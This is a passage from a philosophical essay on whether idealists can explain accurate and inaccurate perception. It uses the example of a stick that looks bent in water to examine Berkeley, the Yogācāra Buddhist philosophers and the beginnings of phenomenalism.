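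Some versions of (c) do come close to (b), though. Suppose people defined the temperature of a room as the average reading of the thermometers in it. Any one thermometer could be wrong as long as there were others, but they could not all be too high. If there were only one, it would be right whatever it showed. Anti-realist idealists treat the shape of a stick rather like this. According to Chalmers, they commonly say that illusions are appearances that are abnormal or don't fit with the rest. Ann's experience can therefore be wrong, but the scope for error shrinks as the other experiences become fewer or count for less.

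To keep (c) apart from (a) and (b), then, a defender has to say which experiences make up the target without relying on the notion of accuracy that the answer is meant to explain. Yetter-Chappell describes the world as made up of experiences just like all the possible accurate ones, and notes that it would be circular to define an accurate experience as one that the world contains. She relies instead on our intuitive sense of which experiences are accurate. This avoids the circularity, but a critic who doubts that idealists are entitled to that sense will want to know where it comes from.

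The defender also has to say what connects Ann's experience with this stick rather than with a similar one further downstream. A realist would usually say that light travelled from this stick to her eyes. An idealist can perhaps say so too, but then has to explain what light is and how one collection of experiences can affect another.

### The comparison with physicalism

Physicalists also think everything is of one kind. In their view, Ann's experience is a brain process, the stick is a piece of wood, and both are entirely physical. Nobody concludes from this that her experience must match the stick, or that there is nothing for it to match. A thermometer and the air around it are both physical, and the thermometer can still be wrong. An idealist can likewise say that two things may both consist of experience and fail to match.

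The simplest form of the charge fails because, as Smithson points out, idealists who believe in a reality outside human minds can adopt the realist's general account of illusion. An experience is then free of illusion if it aligns, in some sense, with that reality.

Someone might object that experience presents the stick as solid and external, and that nothing made of experience could be like that. Kastrup replies that we find this felt concreteness only in experience, so it is not evidence of anything outside consciousness. It also matters how much an experience conveys about the nature of things. Siegel, a philosopher of perception, describes a proposal by Chalmers that an experience sets a condition many different properties could meet, as long as they satisfy certain causal and structural constraints. If so, Ann's experience may leave open what sticks are ultimately made of. But the constraints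 cannot be purely structural because, as the mathematician Max Newman pointed out, almost any large enough collection of things has relations with the required structure.

Yetter-Chappell thinks the comparison with materialism favours the idealist. A strawberry looks red in a simple, striking way, but scientists can tell us only which wavelengths its surface reflects. She concludes that if materialism is true, the world is very unlike how it appears. On her view, the red we see is literally part of the strawberry. A materialist can answer that being red just is reflecting light in a certain way, so the strawberry is as red as it looks. The idealist is at no disadvantage here, whichever of them is right about colour.

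The comparison is less helpful to anti-realist idealists. A physicalist begins with a stick that has its shape whether or not anyone perceives it, and then asks how a brain represents it. A realist idealist can do much the same. An anti-realist idealist begins with the appearances and has to construct the stick from them, so a better comparison is with the thermometers whose average determines the temperature.

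One attraction of idealism is that it promises to remove doubts about whether we know anything of the external world. Realist idealists find this promise harder to keep because their view is closer to physicalism. Smithson argues that if our experiences sometimes fail to match an outside reality made of experience, it seems possible that they always fail to. A scientist might be keeping somebody's brain in a vat and feeding it artificial signals, even if the vat and the scientist ultimately consist of experience. Yetter-Chappell accepts that her idealism gives no special answer to the sceptic. This undermines one argument for idealism, but it doesn't support the charge, since accuracy isn't trivial if all our experiences could be wrong.

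### Four tests

An idealist needs to say more about the target than that it is "some other experience". Four tests can show whether the idealist has said enough.

A theory should allow for inaccurate experiences, including some that the perceiver cannot recognise as inaccurate at the time. In *Idealism and Scepticism*, Puryear defends a reading of Berkeley that allows for inaccurate experiences, but apparently not for ones the perceiver cannot recognise. On this reading, an experience is accurate if it is vivid and orderly enough and fits with the perceiver's other experiences. Most dreams do not fit, so they are not accurate. But Berkeley thought that people could not be wrong about how vivid their experiences are or whether they fit together, and Puryear concludes that someone who reflects on these matters is in no danger of illusion. This is a good answer to the sceptic, but it seems to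 imply that a person whose hallucinations were vivid and consistent enough would be perceiving accurately.

When people describe what they see, they talk about things like deer and elms. Crane and French note in *Problem of Perception* that these are, on the face of it, distinct from the particular experience. Sankara similarly observes that when somebody perceives a jar and later remembers it, the perceiving and the remembering are different, but the jar is the same. He adds that the smell of milk differs from its taste, although the milk is one thing.

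One could try to do without a distinct target by finding a mark of accuracy in the experience itself. J. L. Austin, whom Smithson quotes, insisted that seeing a stick refracted in water is not exactly like seeing a bent stick. Austin may be right about sticks, but Smithson replies that experience depends on the outside world only through a chain of causes that ends in the nervous system. If the last links were the same, the experience would presumably feel the same, whatever had started the chain. An accurate experience and an inaccurate one could then be exactly alike, so the difference between them must lie elsewhere.

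*One target for several perceivers.* Ann and Ben can disagree about the shape of the stick only if there is one stick for them to disagree about. Puryear discusses an example from Anthony Brueckner, who imagined having an experience as of a purple rat on the table. If the experience only has to fit with Brueckner's other experiences, the rat could be real for him and absent for everyone else in the room. Brueckner objected that this would require a sort of multiverse, with the rat in one branch and not in others. Puryear sees no difficulty in that and compares it to the view that colours exist only in the mind, on which a rat might be purple for one person and grey for another. But his comparison still involves one rat that both people see, which is missing from Brueckner's example.

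The alternative is to require that an experience fit with those of other people. This allows Brueckner to be wrong about the rat, but he can no longer be sure that he is right, because he cannot inspect anyone else's experiences. A theory that allows for this kind of error is therefore likely to reintroduce some scepticism.

Accurate perception helps people act, and a theory of accuracy should explain why getting things right is so useful, both in everyday tasks and in science. For example, light bends as it leaves water, so a fish looks closer to the surface than it is, and someone who aims a spear straight at where it appears to be will tend to miss. People who know how light bends can correct their aim and predict how a half-submerged stick will look.

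Defining accurate perceptions as the ones that lead to success would be too easy. Royce's *Error and Truth* distinguishes false opinions from blunders, which are actions that miss their goal. A false opinion can cause a blunder, but people also blunder without one. Someone who sees exactly where the fish is may still miss it because of a poor throw. Hoffman and his critics disagree about whether a perception that tracks only what is useful counts as accurate.

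According to the abstract of Yetter-Chappell's *The view from everywhere* (2025), something outside us must sustain objects when nobody perceives them and explain why our perceptions are regular. An idealist who posits no such thing might still have a coherent notion of accuracy, on which people can misperceive and Ann and Ben can perceive the same stick. But it would then be a remarkable coincidence that people who perceive the stick accurately can so often pick it up.

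## Berkeley: physical things are ideas

Berkeley set out his idealism in two early books, *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710) and *Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713). In the *Dialogues*, Philonous speaks for Berkeley, and Hylas begins as a believer in matter. Berkeley uses "idea" to mean anything a mind is immediately aware of, such as a colour, a sound or a pain. He thinks the world contains only ideas and the minds, or "spirits", that have them, and that physical things are collections of ideas. A cherry, for example, is a certain redness, roundness, softness and tartness, which people call by one name because they find them together.

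The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs Berkeley's argument in three steps: we perceive ordinary objects, such as houses and mountains; we perceive only ideas; so ordinary objects are ideas. An opponent can reply that we *immediately* perceive only ideas, but that we perceive material things by means of the ideas that represent them. Berkeley attributed this view to Descartes and Locke, and took them to mean that ideas represent things by resembling them. He answered with what scholars call the likeness principle.

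### The likeness principle

"An idea can be like nothing but an idea," Berkeley writes in the *Principles*. He asks whether we can perceive the material things that our ideas supposedly copy. If we can, he argues, they are ideas too. If we can't, it makes no sense to say that a colour is like something invisible, or that hardness is like something intangible.

If Berkeley is right, the charge of incoherence applies to his opponents. They think a perception of a tree is accurate when it resembles a material tree, but no perception could meet this standard, and the idea of meeting it may not even make sense. Philonous adds that our ideas of a thing keep changing while the thing supposedly stays the same. For instance, a tree looks bigger as we walk towards it. These ideas can't all be true copies, and we couldn't tell which ones were true without some other access to the original.

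Berkeley says little in print about why the principle is true. In *Why Can An Idea Be Like Nothing But Another Idea?*, West (2021) compares several explanations. According to Phillip Cummins, Berkeley thought that things resemble each other only if they have qualities of the same general kind, as red and blue are both colours. On this reading, Berkeley also thought that all qualities of one kind exist in the same way. If the red we perceive can't exist unperceived, neither can any other colour, so anything that resembles our idea in colour must be perceived. A materialist could accept this reasoning but deny that the shapes we perceive exist only while we perceive them.

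Kenneth Winkler relies on an entry in Berkeley's private notebooks, which says that two things "cannot be said to be alike or unlike" until someone has compared them. Since a mind can compare only its own ideas, nobody could discover that an idea resembled a material thing. To reach the likeness principle, Berkeley would also have to assume that we can't say two things are alike if we could never find out that they are. West objects that Berkeley left this argument out of his published books. The argument would also rule out a likeness that Berkeley accepts. Nobody can compare their own ideas with somebody else's, so we couldn't say that Ann's idea of red is like Ben's. But Berkeley says in the *Principles* that we conceive of other people's ideas by means of our own, which we suppose to resemble them.

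West thinks Berkeley relied instead on what people can conceive. On this reading, two things are alike only if they share an intrinsic property, which is one a thing has apart from its relations to other things. Only ideas have intrinsic properties that we can conceive of in the strict sense. So if an idea resembled something other than an idea, it would have a property we could not conceive of. But Berkeley thinks nothing in an idea is hidden from the person who has it; as Hylas says, what he does not perceive can be no part of his idea.

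Locke could reply that we can conceive of a material thing's shape, and that a stick and our idea of it can both be straight. West's reading, like Cummins's, leaves Berkeley relying on a claim that a believer in matter would dispute. West also points out that Thomas Reid and Mary Shepherd both accepted the principle but rejected Berkeley's idealism. Anyone who thinks we can perceive a thing without having an idea that resembles it can consistently do both.

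Bartha (2022), in *Resemblance, Representation and Scepticism*, questions whether Berkeley was trying to show that ideas can't represent matter at all. That argument would need to assume that representation requires resemblance, a premise Berkeley never states. Bartha thinks Berkeley concluded only that matter cannot have qualities like the ones we perceive.

This weaker conclusion may be a bigger problem for the materialist. If experiences have accuracy conditions, as newspaper stories do, an experience can represent a stick without resembling it. But if the experience presents the stick as straight, and nothing material can be straight in the way we perceive things to be, the experience is inaccurate. The materialist could appeal instead to a structural match, which doesn't require shared qualities. For example, higher notes can correspond to higher marks on a page of music, although no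 mark is like a sound.

### The oar in the water

Hylas accuses Philonous of changing all things into ideas. Philonous answers that he is changing "ideas into things", because he takes what others call mere appearances to be the real things. This removes the doubt about whether our ideas match something behind them. But if an idea has no hidden features, and a thing is just a collection of ideas, it is hard to see how anyone could perceive a thing wrongly.

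Berkeley made this problem worse by arguing that we have no good reason to treat any one appearance as the true one. The same water can feel hot to one hand and cold to the other, and he thought it arbitrary to assume that human senses reveal the real qualities of things when other animals perceive them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that Berkeley's cherry must be red, purple, grey, sweet, tart, large and small.

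Hylas asks how, on this view, a person could be wrong to think that the moon is about a foot across, that a distant square tower is round, or that an oar with one end in the water is crooked. Berkeley has Philonous reply that what the person immediately sees is certainly crooked, and that supposing them wrong about that would be a contradiction. They go wrong if they conclude that the oar will still look crooked when they take it out of the water, or that it will feel the way crooked things usually feel. Similarly, we do not see the earth move, but it would be a mistake to infer that we wouldn't see it move if we watched from another planet.

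Immediate perception is therefore always accurate, but we can be wrong about what we will perceive next or would perceive in other circumstances. The encyclopedia entry applies this to a cherry that looks grey in dim light. The grey idea is as much a part of the cherry as the red idea someone has in daylight. A person who thinks the cherry would look grey in daylight is wrong, and people should not ordinarily call it grey, because others will think they mean that it looks grey in daylight.

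So Berkeley takes our judgement to be about ideas other than the experience itself, including some that nobody may ever have. A person who glances at the oar and walks away can still have a false expectation about how it would feel. If nobody touches the oar, it isn't obvious what makes that expectation false, and Berkeley ultimately has to appeal to God to explain this.

### Real things and chimeras

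Dreams and hallucinations raise a further problem, because a person who seems to see an oar may not be seeing one at all. Berkeley says the ideas that make up real things are more vivid than imagined ones, occur in a regular order, and fit together. They also don't depend on our will. We can imagine a golden mountain whenever we like, but we can't decide what we see when we open our eyes.

Order matters most in distinguishing perception from dreams and hallucinations. Berkeley thinks God produces our ideas of sense according to fixed rules, which we call the laws of nature. Someone who dreams of a fire, by contrast, usually finds no ashes the next day. Independence of the will is not enough to distinguish them, since we don't choose our dreams or hallucinations either. Vividness is unreliable because a ship in fog can look fainter than a monster in a nightmare.

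Philonous argues that believers in matter have no better way than he does to tell real things from "chimeras", or imaginary ones. Whatever they use must be some difference they perceive, and he can use it too. This is a good point about how we *tell* what is real. But a materialist treats vividness and order only as evidence that something is real, and can say that a vivid, orderly hallucination would still be a hallucination. Berkeley can't say this because, as Puryear notes, he thinks being real consists in having these qualities.

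Brueckner originally used the purple rat in an objection to Berkeley. He read Berkeley as requiring a person's ideas to fit with each other and with other people's ideas, which would bring back the scepticism that Berkeley hoped to remove.

Puryear replies that Berkeley requires coherence only within a single mind. In the *Principles* Berkeley writes about the regular order in which a person's ideas arrive, and in the *Dialogues* about how they fit with the rest of that person's life. Puryear knows of only one passage about other people's ideas, which concerns the biblical miracle of water turned into wine. Berkeley says there that if everyone at the table saw, smelled, tasted and drank wine, and felt its effects, he would have no doubt that it was real. Puryear observes that this makes agreement sufficient for us to recognise something as real, but not necessary. Brueckner (2014) responded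 in the two-page *More on Idealism and Skepticism*.

Elsewhere in the *Dialogues*, Hylas says that a hundred other people in the garden would see the same trees and flowers, but would not share what he imagines. Philonous agrees that this is a difference between objects of sense and objects of imagination. He doesn't say that a thing only one person can perceive is unreal, so the passage is consistent with Puryear's reading. But it suggests that Berkeley expected real things to be available to everyone.

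Even on Puryear's reading, we cannot be fully sure that our ideas fit together. Philonous says that dreams don't connect with "the preceding and subsequent transactions of our lives", but nobody can check the subsequent ones in advance. A dream that has been orderly so far may end with the dreamer waking up in bed. Berkeley can therefore allow for illusions that a person cannot recognise at the time, but only by giving up some of the certainty he promised.

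### Microscopes and shared objects

Hylas asks why anyone would use a microscope to learn the true nature of a thing if the senses already reveal it. Philonous replies that, strictly speaking, we don't see the same object through a microscope that we saw without it, or even see the same object that we feel. He says people give one name to different ideas they find connected, because language would be unusable if every variation had its own name. In his view, people use a microscope to learn which further ideas are connected with the ones they already have.

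The edge of a razor looks smooth to the naked eye and jagged under a microscope. On Berkeley's account, neither appearance is truer, and only someone who expected the edge to look smooth under the microscope would be mistaken. We learn about the razor by discovering more connections among ideas, not by obtaining an idea that resembles it more closely.

Berkeley can explain a good deal of science this way. If a watch keeps time, we expect to find working gears when we open it. Berkeley thinks God could give us ideas of a running watch with nothing inside, but only by breaking the laws of nature He has established. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berkeley thinks scientists explain events by showing that they follow from general regularities. They can do this without finding out what ultimately causes our ideas.

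Hylas objects that an idea in his mind can't also be in Philonous's, so no two people ever see the same thing. Philonous replies that people ordinarily say "the same" when they notice no difference, and that in this sense two people can see the same thing. Philosophers have stricter notions of identity, but he thinks they are arguing about a word. He gives the example of a house whose builders keep the outer walls and replace all the rooms. One person may call it the same house and another may not, even if they agree on everything that has happened to it.

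This reply works best when people's perceptions agree. It helps less when Ann sees a crooked stick and Ben feels a straight one, because their ideas obviously differ. A better answer is that a stick is a collection of ideas. The encyclopedia entry suggests that two people perceive the same object if each perceives part of the same collection. But something has to make Ann's and Ben's ideas parts of one collection, and neither can observe the other's ideas to find a connection.

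### Whether God's ideas reopen the gap

Hylas points out that believers in matter can refer everyone's ideas to one external original. Philonous replies that he can too, since there may be an "archetype" of the tree in God's mind, external to every human mind. Such an archetype gives Ann and Ben a common target and explains how a tree can exist when no human perceives it.

But if our perceptions have to resemble God's ideas, how do we know that they do? Philonous thought his opponents could not answer the same question about matter. The likeness principle does not directly rule out the resemblance, because God's ideas are still ideas. However, Berkeley denies that God has sensations, and Philonous himself had asked how something that can be sensed could be like something that cannot. The encyclopedia entry concludes that our sensory ideas can't be copies of God's. It adds that God's ideas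 are eternal and include every possible object, whereas trees come and go and many possible trees never exist.

Charles McCracken proposed that unperceived things depend on God's will as well as His understanding. Winkler adds that God never wills anything without having an idea of it. According to the entry, which combines these two claims, a thing exists at a certain time if God has an idea that goes with a decision about what people would perceive. For example, a tree exists in an empty courtyard because God has decided that anyone who looked there in suitable conditions would have the idea of a tree.

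This reading fits well with the oar passage. An expectation is accurate if it agrees with what God has decided people would perceive, and nobody's idea has to resemble God's. How things have appeared so far may still differ from how they would appear in other circumstances, but we can often check by going to look. We can't be certain that God will keep to the same rules tomorrow, though believers in matter have a similar problem with the laws of physics.

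In *Berkeley: Ideas, Immaterialism, and Objective Presence*, Fields interprets Berkeley's ideas as acts of the mind that take external things as their immediate objects, which would avoid copies altogether. Fields acknowledges that this goes against a scholarly consensus. This interpretation would bring Berkeley closer to direct realism, but it would need a different explanation of Philonous's claim that the person looking at the oar immediately perceives something crooked.

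### The stick and the four tests

In his *New Theory of Vision* (1709), Berkeley argued that what we see and what we feel by touch have no properties in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a person born blind who gained sight would not know just by looking which of two objects was a cube and which a sphere. They would have to learn how each shape they had felt looked. So the crooked shape Ann sees doesn't contradict the straight one Ben feels, and both belong to the stick.

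Berkeley can still explain why people call the stick straight. Calling it crooked would lead others to expect it to look crooked out of the water and feel crooked in the hand. He also has a reason for giving touch some priority over sight. He thinks we learn to use what we see as a sign of what we would feel if we moved in certain ways, and what we feel often helps or hurts us.

If Ann knows about refraction and expects the stick to feel straight, Berkeley finds no error in her. Most people would say that the stick still looks different from how it is. Berkeley could accommodate this with his theory of vision, on which visual ideas suggest tangible ones through habit. The crooked look may suggest a crooked feel to Ann even though she knows better, and he could call her experience inaccurate because what it suggests is false. Experiences could then be inaccurate, as well as judgements. But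 their accuracy would depend on the person's habits, and someone who had handled half-submerged sticks all their life might have the same visual idea without any inaccuracy.

With this addition, Berkeley's theory does fairly well on the four tests. What the crooked look suggests to Ann can be false without her being able to tell from the look alone. The look's target is also distinct from her present idea, because it consists of what she would feel or see in other circumstances. The theory is weaker for several perceivers, since coherence within one mind doesn't give people a common target. God's decisions provide one, but then nobody can establish that a thing is real just by examining their own ideas.

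Berkeley also has a simple explanation of why accurate perception is useful. God produces visual and tangible ideas in a regular order, so someone who correctly anticipates how the stick will feel can reach into the water and pick it up. But this explanation is only as good as the case for God. Without God or some replacement, Berkeley could not explain why Ann's and Ben's ideas are so well coordinated, or what makes it true, when nobody is touching the stick, that it would feel straight.

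## Buddhist arguments that there is only experience: Vasubandhu, Dignāga and Dharmakīrti

Berkeley relied on God to coordinate what different people perceive. More than a thousand years earlier, the Yogācāra philosophers Vasubandhu (fourth or fifth century), Dignāga (around 500) and Dharmakīrti (sixth or seventh century) had argued that there is only experience. Instead of God, they relied on karma, the principle that people's deliberate actions shape what they later experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Yogācāra* (2024), the school held that actions leave "seeds" in a layer of the mind below awareness, called the store consciousness, and that these seeds later ripen into experiences. Buddhists deny that there is a lasting self, so they think of a mind as a stream of passing events.

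### The opponent's four demands

Vasubandhu's *Twenty Verses*, on which he also wrote a commentary, opens with the claim that the whole world of rebirth is "Manifestation-Only" (translated in Silk 2016, *Materials Toward the Study of Vasubandhu’s Viṁśikā (I)*). A manifestation is a cognition in which something seems to be present. Vasubandhu compares ordinary perception to an eye disease that makes people see hairs or a second moon.

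An imagined opponent objects that ordinary perception differs from the disease in four ways. People see a village only in a particular place and only at particular times. Everyone who is there sees it, whereas only the patient sees the hairs. Ordinary objects also have effects that dreamed ones lack, as when real food relieves hunger. The opponent asks how experience could have these features without external objects.

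Vasubandhu uses dreams to answer the demands about place and time. A dreamer sees a garden in a particular place at a particular moment, though no garden is there, so a single experience can have a definite setting without an external object. But someone who walks to the park every day keeps finding the same oak there, and dreams are rarely so stable. A realist can explain the repetition by saying that the oak stays where it is. The comparison with dreams doesn't explain it, so Vasubandhu needs karma to do so.

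Dreams don't explain how people share experiences, since people dream alone. Vasubandhu therefore uses the example of hungry ghosts, beings who suffer for what they did in earlier lives. They all see a river of pus, guarded by figures with staffs and swords, because similar past deeds are producing their effects in all of them at once. A reader who doesn't believe in hungry ghosts can treat this as a thought experiment. Minds with matching histories could have matching experiences without affecting each other, just as two clocks can show the same time.

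But ordinary agreement is more complicated than this. If two strangers stand on opposite sides of a statue, one sees its face and the other its back, and if they change places, each sees what the other saw. A realist can explain this with just one statue and some geometry. Later Yogācāra authors say that people's minds contain common seeds, left by actions they shared in the past. These seeds would have to account for all the geometry, which makes them much more complicated than the hungry-ghost example suggests.

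Vasubandhu points out that a man can ejaculate during an erotic dream although he has no partner. This one example is enough to show that an experience can have real effects when its apparent object is absent. But it doesn't explain why eating dinner relieves hunger and dreaming of dinner does not. Vasubandhu can only say that the two experiences have different causes and lead to different further experiences.

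The Buddhist hells meet all four demands. Their inhabitants see the same guards at the same times and places, and the guards cause them terrible pain. Vasubandhu argues that the guards cannot be real beings, because the burning iron ground would then hurt them too much for them to torture anyone. The opponent suggests that the inhabitants' karma produces guards made of matter. Vasubandhu asks why karma would not simply produce experiences of guards. The inhabitants' deeds left traces in their minds, so he thinks the results should appear there too.

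Mark Siderits, a philosopher who works on Buddhism, calls this an appeal to "lightness", the preference for theories with fewer kinds of entity. The appeal has some force against a fellow Buddhist who agrees that karma produces the guards, but much less against somebody who doubts that karma produces anything. Roy Perrett has also asked why, if lightness is what counts, we shouldn't prefer solipsism, which needs only one mind.

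### How minds affect one another

Vasubandhu accepted that other minds exist. His opponent asks how a bad teacher could corrupt anyone, or a butcher kill a ram, if nobody has a voice or a body. Vasubandhu replies that an event in one stream of mind can directly cause an event in another. The butcher's mind causes a change in the ram's mind that ends the ram's life. He supports this with a story his opponents accepted, in which some sages emptied the Daṇḍaka forest of living things by their anger alone.

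Direct influence between minds explains agreement better than matching histories do, because it can keep people's experiences coordinated over time. But two parties of explorers who land on an uninhabited island a century apart may draw the same coastline without having heard of each other, and it is hard to see which mind could have passed the shape of the coast to the second party. Vasubandhu would presumably have to appeal to common seeds again, and these would then explain much of what Berkeley explained by God's decisions.

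If Ben's mind acts on Ann's, there is something outside Ann's experience for it to match. This earlier looked like the idealist's best answer to the charge, but Vasubandhu does not use it. He writes that if one manifestation had another as its external object, manifestations would have external objects after all. He also says that even people who can read minds do not know other minds as they really are, because they still divide experience into a subject and an object. So on his view, another mind can cause an experience without being what makes it accurate.

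Dharmakīrti later argued that an idealist can infer that other minds exist. My own speech and movements follow from my intentions. I also have experiences of speech and movement that don't follow from my intentions, so these probably follow from somebody else's. A realist reasons the same way, and Dharmakīrti thought neither had an advantage. Ratnakīrti, an eleventh-century Yogācāra philosopher, objected that nobody has ever observed the connection between intention and action in any mind but their own, and he concluded that other minds do not ultimately exist.

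### Dignāga's two conditions

So far Vasubandhu has shown at most that we could do without external objects. He also argues that no account of them works. Suppose that things consist of atoms without parts. If an atom has neighbours on six sides, it must have six sides itself, and so has parts. If the neighbours all occupy the same place as the atom, together they take up no more room than one atom. Nor could the ground be a single partless thing, since a person would cross all of it in one step. The argument about atoms is a serious difficulty if atoms build things up by touching, but less of one for modern physics, in which forces hold particles together and no surfaces need to touch.

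Dignāga's *Investigation of the Object of Cognition* sets two conditions on the object of a perception. The object must cause the perception, and it must appear in the perception as it is. Without the second condition, the eye would count as an object of sight, since it also helps cause visual perceptions. Dignāga's argument does not depend on showing that atoms are impossible.

Dignāga grants that atoms might cause a perception of a cup, but they fail the condition about appearance, because people see one smooth cup and not many separate particles. A collection of atoms does appear in the perception, since it has the shape of a cup, but it fails the condition about causing. Dignāga thinks a collection is nothing real beyond its members, and what is not real cannot cause anything.

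Some philosophers proposed a compromise in which each atom has many features, including the combined form that people see. Aiyaswami Shastri translates this proposal in *Alamban Pariksha*, together with a commentary in which Dharmapāla explains the problem with it by comparing a pot and a cup. The two look different because their necks, bellies and bottoms differ, but their atoms are alike. If the form were in the atoms themselves, the pot and the cup should look the same.

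The weak point is the claim that a collection causes nothing. A crowd can bring down a footbridge that no member could bring down alone, even if the crowd is nothing more than its members. Atoms arranged as a cup could likewise act together to produce a perception that the same atoms arranged as a pot would not. Dignāga may not have been consistent about this. In another work, which Chu discusses, he says that the object of perception is many atoms taken as a whole, and an opponent accuses him of contradicting himself. The argument also leaves open whether atoms exist, since its conclusion is only that people do not perceive them.

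Dignāga's own candidate is a form within the cognition. It meets the condition about appearance because it is what appears. It is less clear how part of a cognition could cause that same cognition. Dignāga answers that the form and the cognition always occur together or, alternatively, that an earlier cognition leaves a power that produces a later one.

This very nearly makes accuracy trivial. If the object must be just as it appears, nobody can perceive an object inaccurately. The patient who sees hairs also has a hair-like form in their cognition, and earlier impressions presumably produced it. We can use Dignāga's conditions to identify what an experience is of, but we need another standard to distinguish the patient's hairs from real ones.

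### Cognition that does not deceive

Dharmakīrti supplied such a standard. He defined valid cognition as cognition that is "reliable", or does not deceive, meaning that people can safely act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011) gives the example of someone who seems to see a vase and checks by pouring water into it. If it holds the water, as a vase should, the person was not seeing an illusion.

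A cognition must succeed, and it must also have come about in a reliable way, such as through good reasons or a suitable causal process, rather than by luck. Not every check needs a further check. People can trust their perception of very familiar things, or of water staying in a vase, unless they discover some cause of error.

The texts give only weak support to the reading that Dharmakīrti equates accuracy with success, which would allow a perception to be accurate without corresponding to anything. Stcherbatsky's (1930) translation of his *Drop of Reasoning* opens with the claim that "all successful human action is preceded by right knowledge", which makes success a result of knowledge. According to *The Buddhist Philosophy of Universal Flux*, the commentator Dharmottara held that knowing is complete when a person apprehends the object, and that obtaining it comes afterwards. The encyclopedia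 entry likewise takes success to be Dharmakīrti's account of how people are justified in calling a cognition correct, and attributes to him a weak form of correspondence as his account of truth.

Dharmakīrti thought that to be real is to have causal powers, and he did not separate what a thing is from what it does. When we find out that a vase holds water, we therefore learn something about what it is, so practical success is more than a sign of truth. This sets him apart from those who think perception could be useful without giving us any knowledge of the nature of things.

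Dharmakīrti wrote most of his main work as though external objects existed, and the encyclopedia entry calls it striking how little changes when he gives them up. Even if there is no vase outside the mind, the person presumably still expects certain experiences, such as seeing the water stay where it is, and then either has them or doesn't. So Dharmakīrti still needs correspondence between an expectation and later experiences, much as in Berkeley's treatment of the oar, even though he no longer needs correspondence to matter.

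Dreams are a problem for this test, as they were for Berkeley. A vase in a dream can pass until the dreamer wakes up still thirsty, so the test has to require lasting success. Waking perception does well by that standard, unless people can also wake from ordinary waking life.

### Ordinary correctness and awakening

Vasubandhu thinks they can. His opponent objects that people discover on waking that their dreams were unreal, but nobody makes a similar discovery about waking life. Vasubandhu replies that dreamers don't know their dreams are unreal until they wake, and that ordinary people are still asleep in this sense. He says those who wake first gain an insight free of concepts, then a purified everyday knowledge through which they understand that external objects do not exist.

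The comparison with dreams explains how everybody could be wrong without noticing, but it isn't evidence that they are. We call dreams unreal because we can compare them with waking life, and someone who has not reached awakening has nothing to compare waking life with.

In Vasubandhu's view, ordinary people wrongly divide experience into a perceiving subject and a separate object. *Vasubandhu's Treatise on the Three Natures*, whose authorship scholars dispute, compares this error to a magic show in which the audience sees an elephant. No elephant is there, but the appearance of one occurs and has causes. An awakened person understands that the appearance contains no elephant.

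Yogācāra philosophers can therefore judge the same perception by two standards. By the standard of daily life, seeing a vase that holds water is correct, and seeing hairs because of an eye disease is not. By the standard of awakening, both are mistaken. *Ignorance, epistemology and soteriology 1* explains that Dharmakīrti counted ignorance as a kind of "erroneous perception" rather than just a lack of knowledge. Accuracy by the standard of awakening is not trivial, since almost everyone fails to achieve it.

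The accuracy of the awakened insight is harder to explain, because if subject and object are not two, the insight has no separate object to match. Vasubandhu says only that buddhas know this fully and that it is beyond reasoning, which will not satisfy a critic who suspects that accuracy has become meaningless. The everyday knowledge that follows awakening is easier to defend, because it includes the thought that there are no external objects, which is true if Vasubandhu is right.

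### Whether these philosophers were idealists

Many scholars doubt that Yogācāra was a form of idealism. Some think its philosophers claimed only that people cannot access anything beyond the contents of their own minds, and compare them to Kant, who believed in an unknowable reality behind appearances. Others think these philosophers described experience and set aside the question of what exists. Claus Oetke argues that Vasubandhu's case against atoms shows only that external things are not the direct objects of perception.

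Kellner and Taber (2014), in *Studies in Yogācāra-Vijñānavāda idealism I*, defend the older view that the *Twenty Verses* denies the existence of a material world, based on the whole work and not only the verses about atoms. On their reading, Vasubandhu argues that inference, scripture and perception all fail to establish external objects, and concludes that there are none. This argument is weak, because a thing may exist without anyone being able to prove it, and a similar argument would threaten other minds. But philosophers can hold views for weak reasons, so this does not rule out the reading. Vasubandhu states in his opening commentary, in Silk's translation, that "there is no [real] object at all", which is hard to read as a claim about what people can know.

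Interpreters also disagree about whether even Vasubandhu takes experience to be basic. Some think that when Yogācāra authors reject the division between subject and object, they mean that consciousness is itself an illusion, in which case they would not hold that experience is basic. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard reading, the false appearances must rest on something that exists, and this is a flow of experience that no description captures. Experience would then be basic, but the word "experience" would not have quite its ordinary meaning.

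If Yogācāra authors left room for an unknowable external world, perceptions could be accurate or inaccurate about it, but nobody could tell which. If they denied such a world, accuracy in daily life has to depend on how experiences are connected, and Dharmakīrti's test is their most developed account of this.

### The bent stick

When Ann sees a stick in the water as bent and Ben feels the same stick as straight, their cognitions have different forms. Dignāga's conditions don't favour either of them, but Dharmakīrti's test favours Ben. Going by what she sees, Ann will expect the stick to jam in a straight pipe, while Ben will correctly expect it to slide through. Ben could be wrong about how the stick looks from the bank, but most of what people do with a stick depends on the shape he feels. Ann's perception is not deceptive in every respect, since it can still lead her to the stick.

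If Ann knows about refraction and expects the stick to fit the pipe, Dharmakīrti has the same trouble as Berkeley in finding any error in her. His trouble is worse because he thinks perception is free of concepts, and perception without judgement does not seem to predict anything about pipes. The error appears to lie in the judgement that Ann has learned not to make.

Yogācāra can explain why Ann and Ben both find a stick in that part of the river, and what makes it true, even when nobody is touching the stick, that it would feel straight. Common seeds would produce the right experiences in anyone who reached in. But Ann's seeds are in her mind and Ben's are in his, so their perceptions would have two very similar targets rather than one, and it remains unclear how they could disagree about the same stick. By the standard of awakening they are equally mistaken, because each takes the stick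 to be separate from the experience of it.

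## Phenomenalism: physical things as patterns of possible experience

It seems true that the half-submerged stick would feel straight if someone touched it, even when nobody does. Berkeley explained this by God's decisions, and the Yogācāra philosophers by seeds that past actions leave in the mind. John Stuart Mill, in his 1865 book on the philosophy of Sir William Hamilton, held instead that physical things consist in what people could experience, a view philosophers call *phenomenalism*. Riley (2023), in *Michael Pelczar, Phenomenalism*, gives two common slogans for it: "Berkeley without God" and "Kant without noumena", noumena being Kant's unknowable things in themselves.

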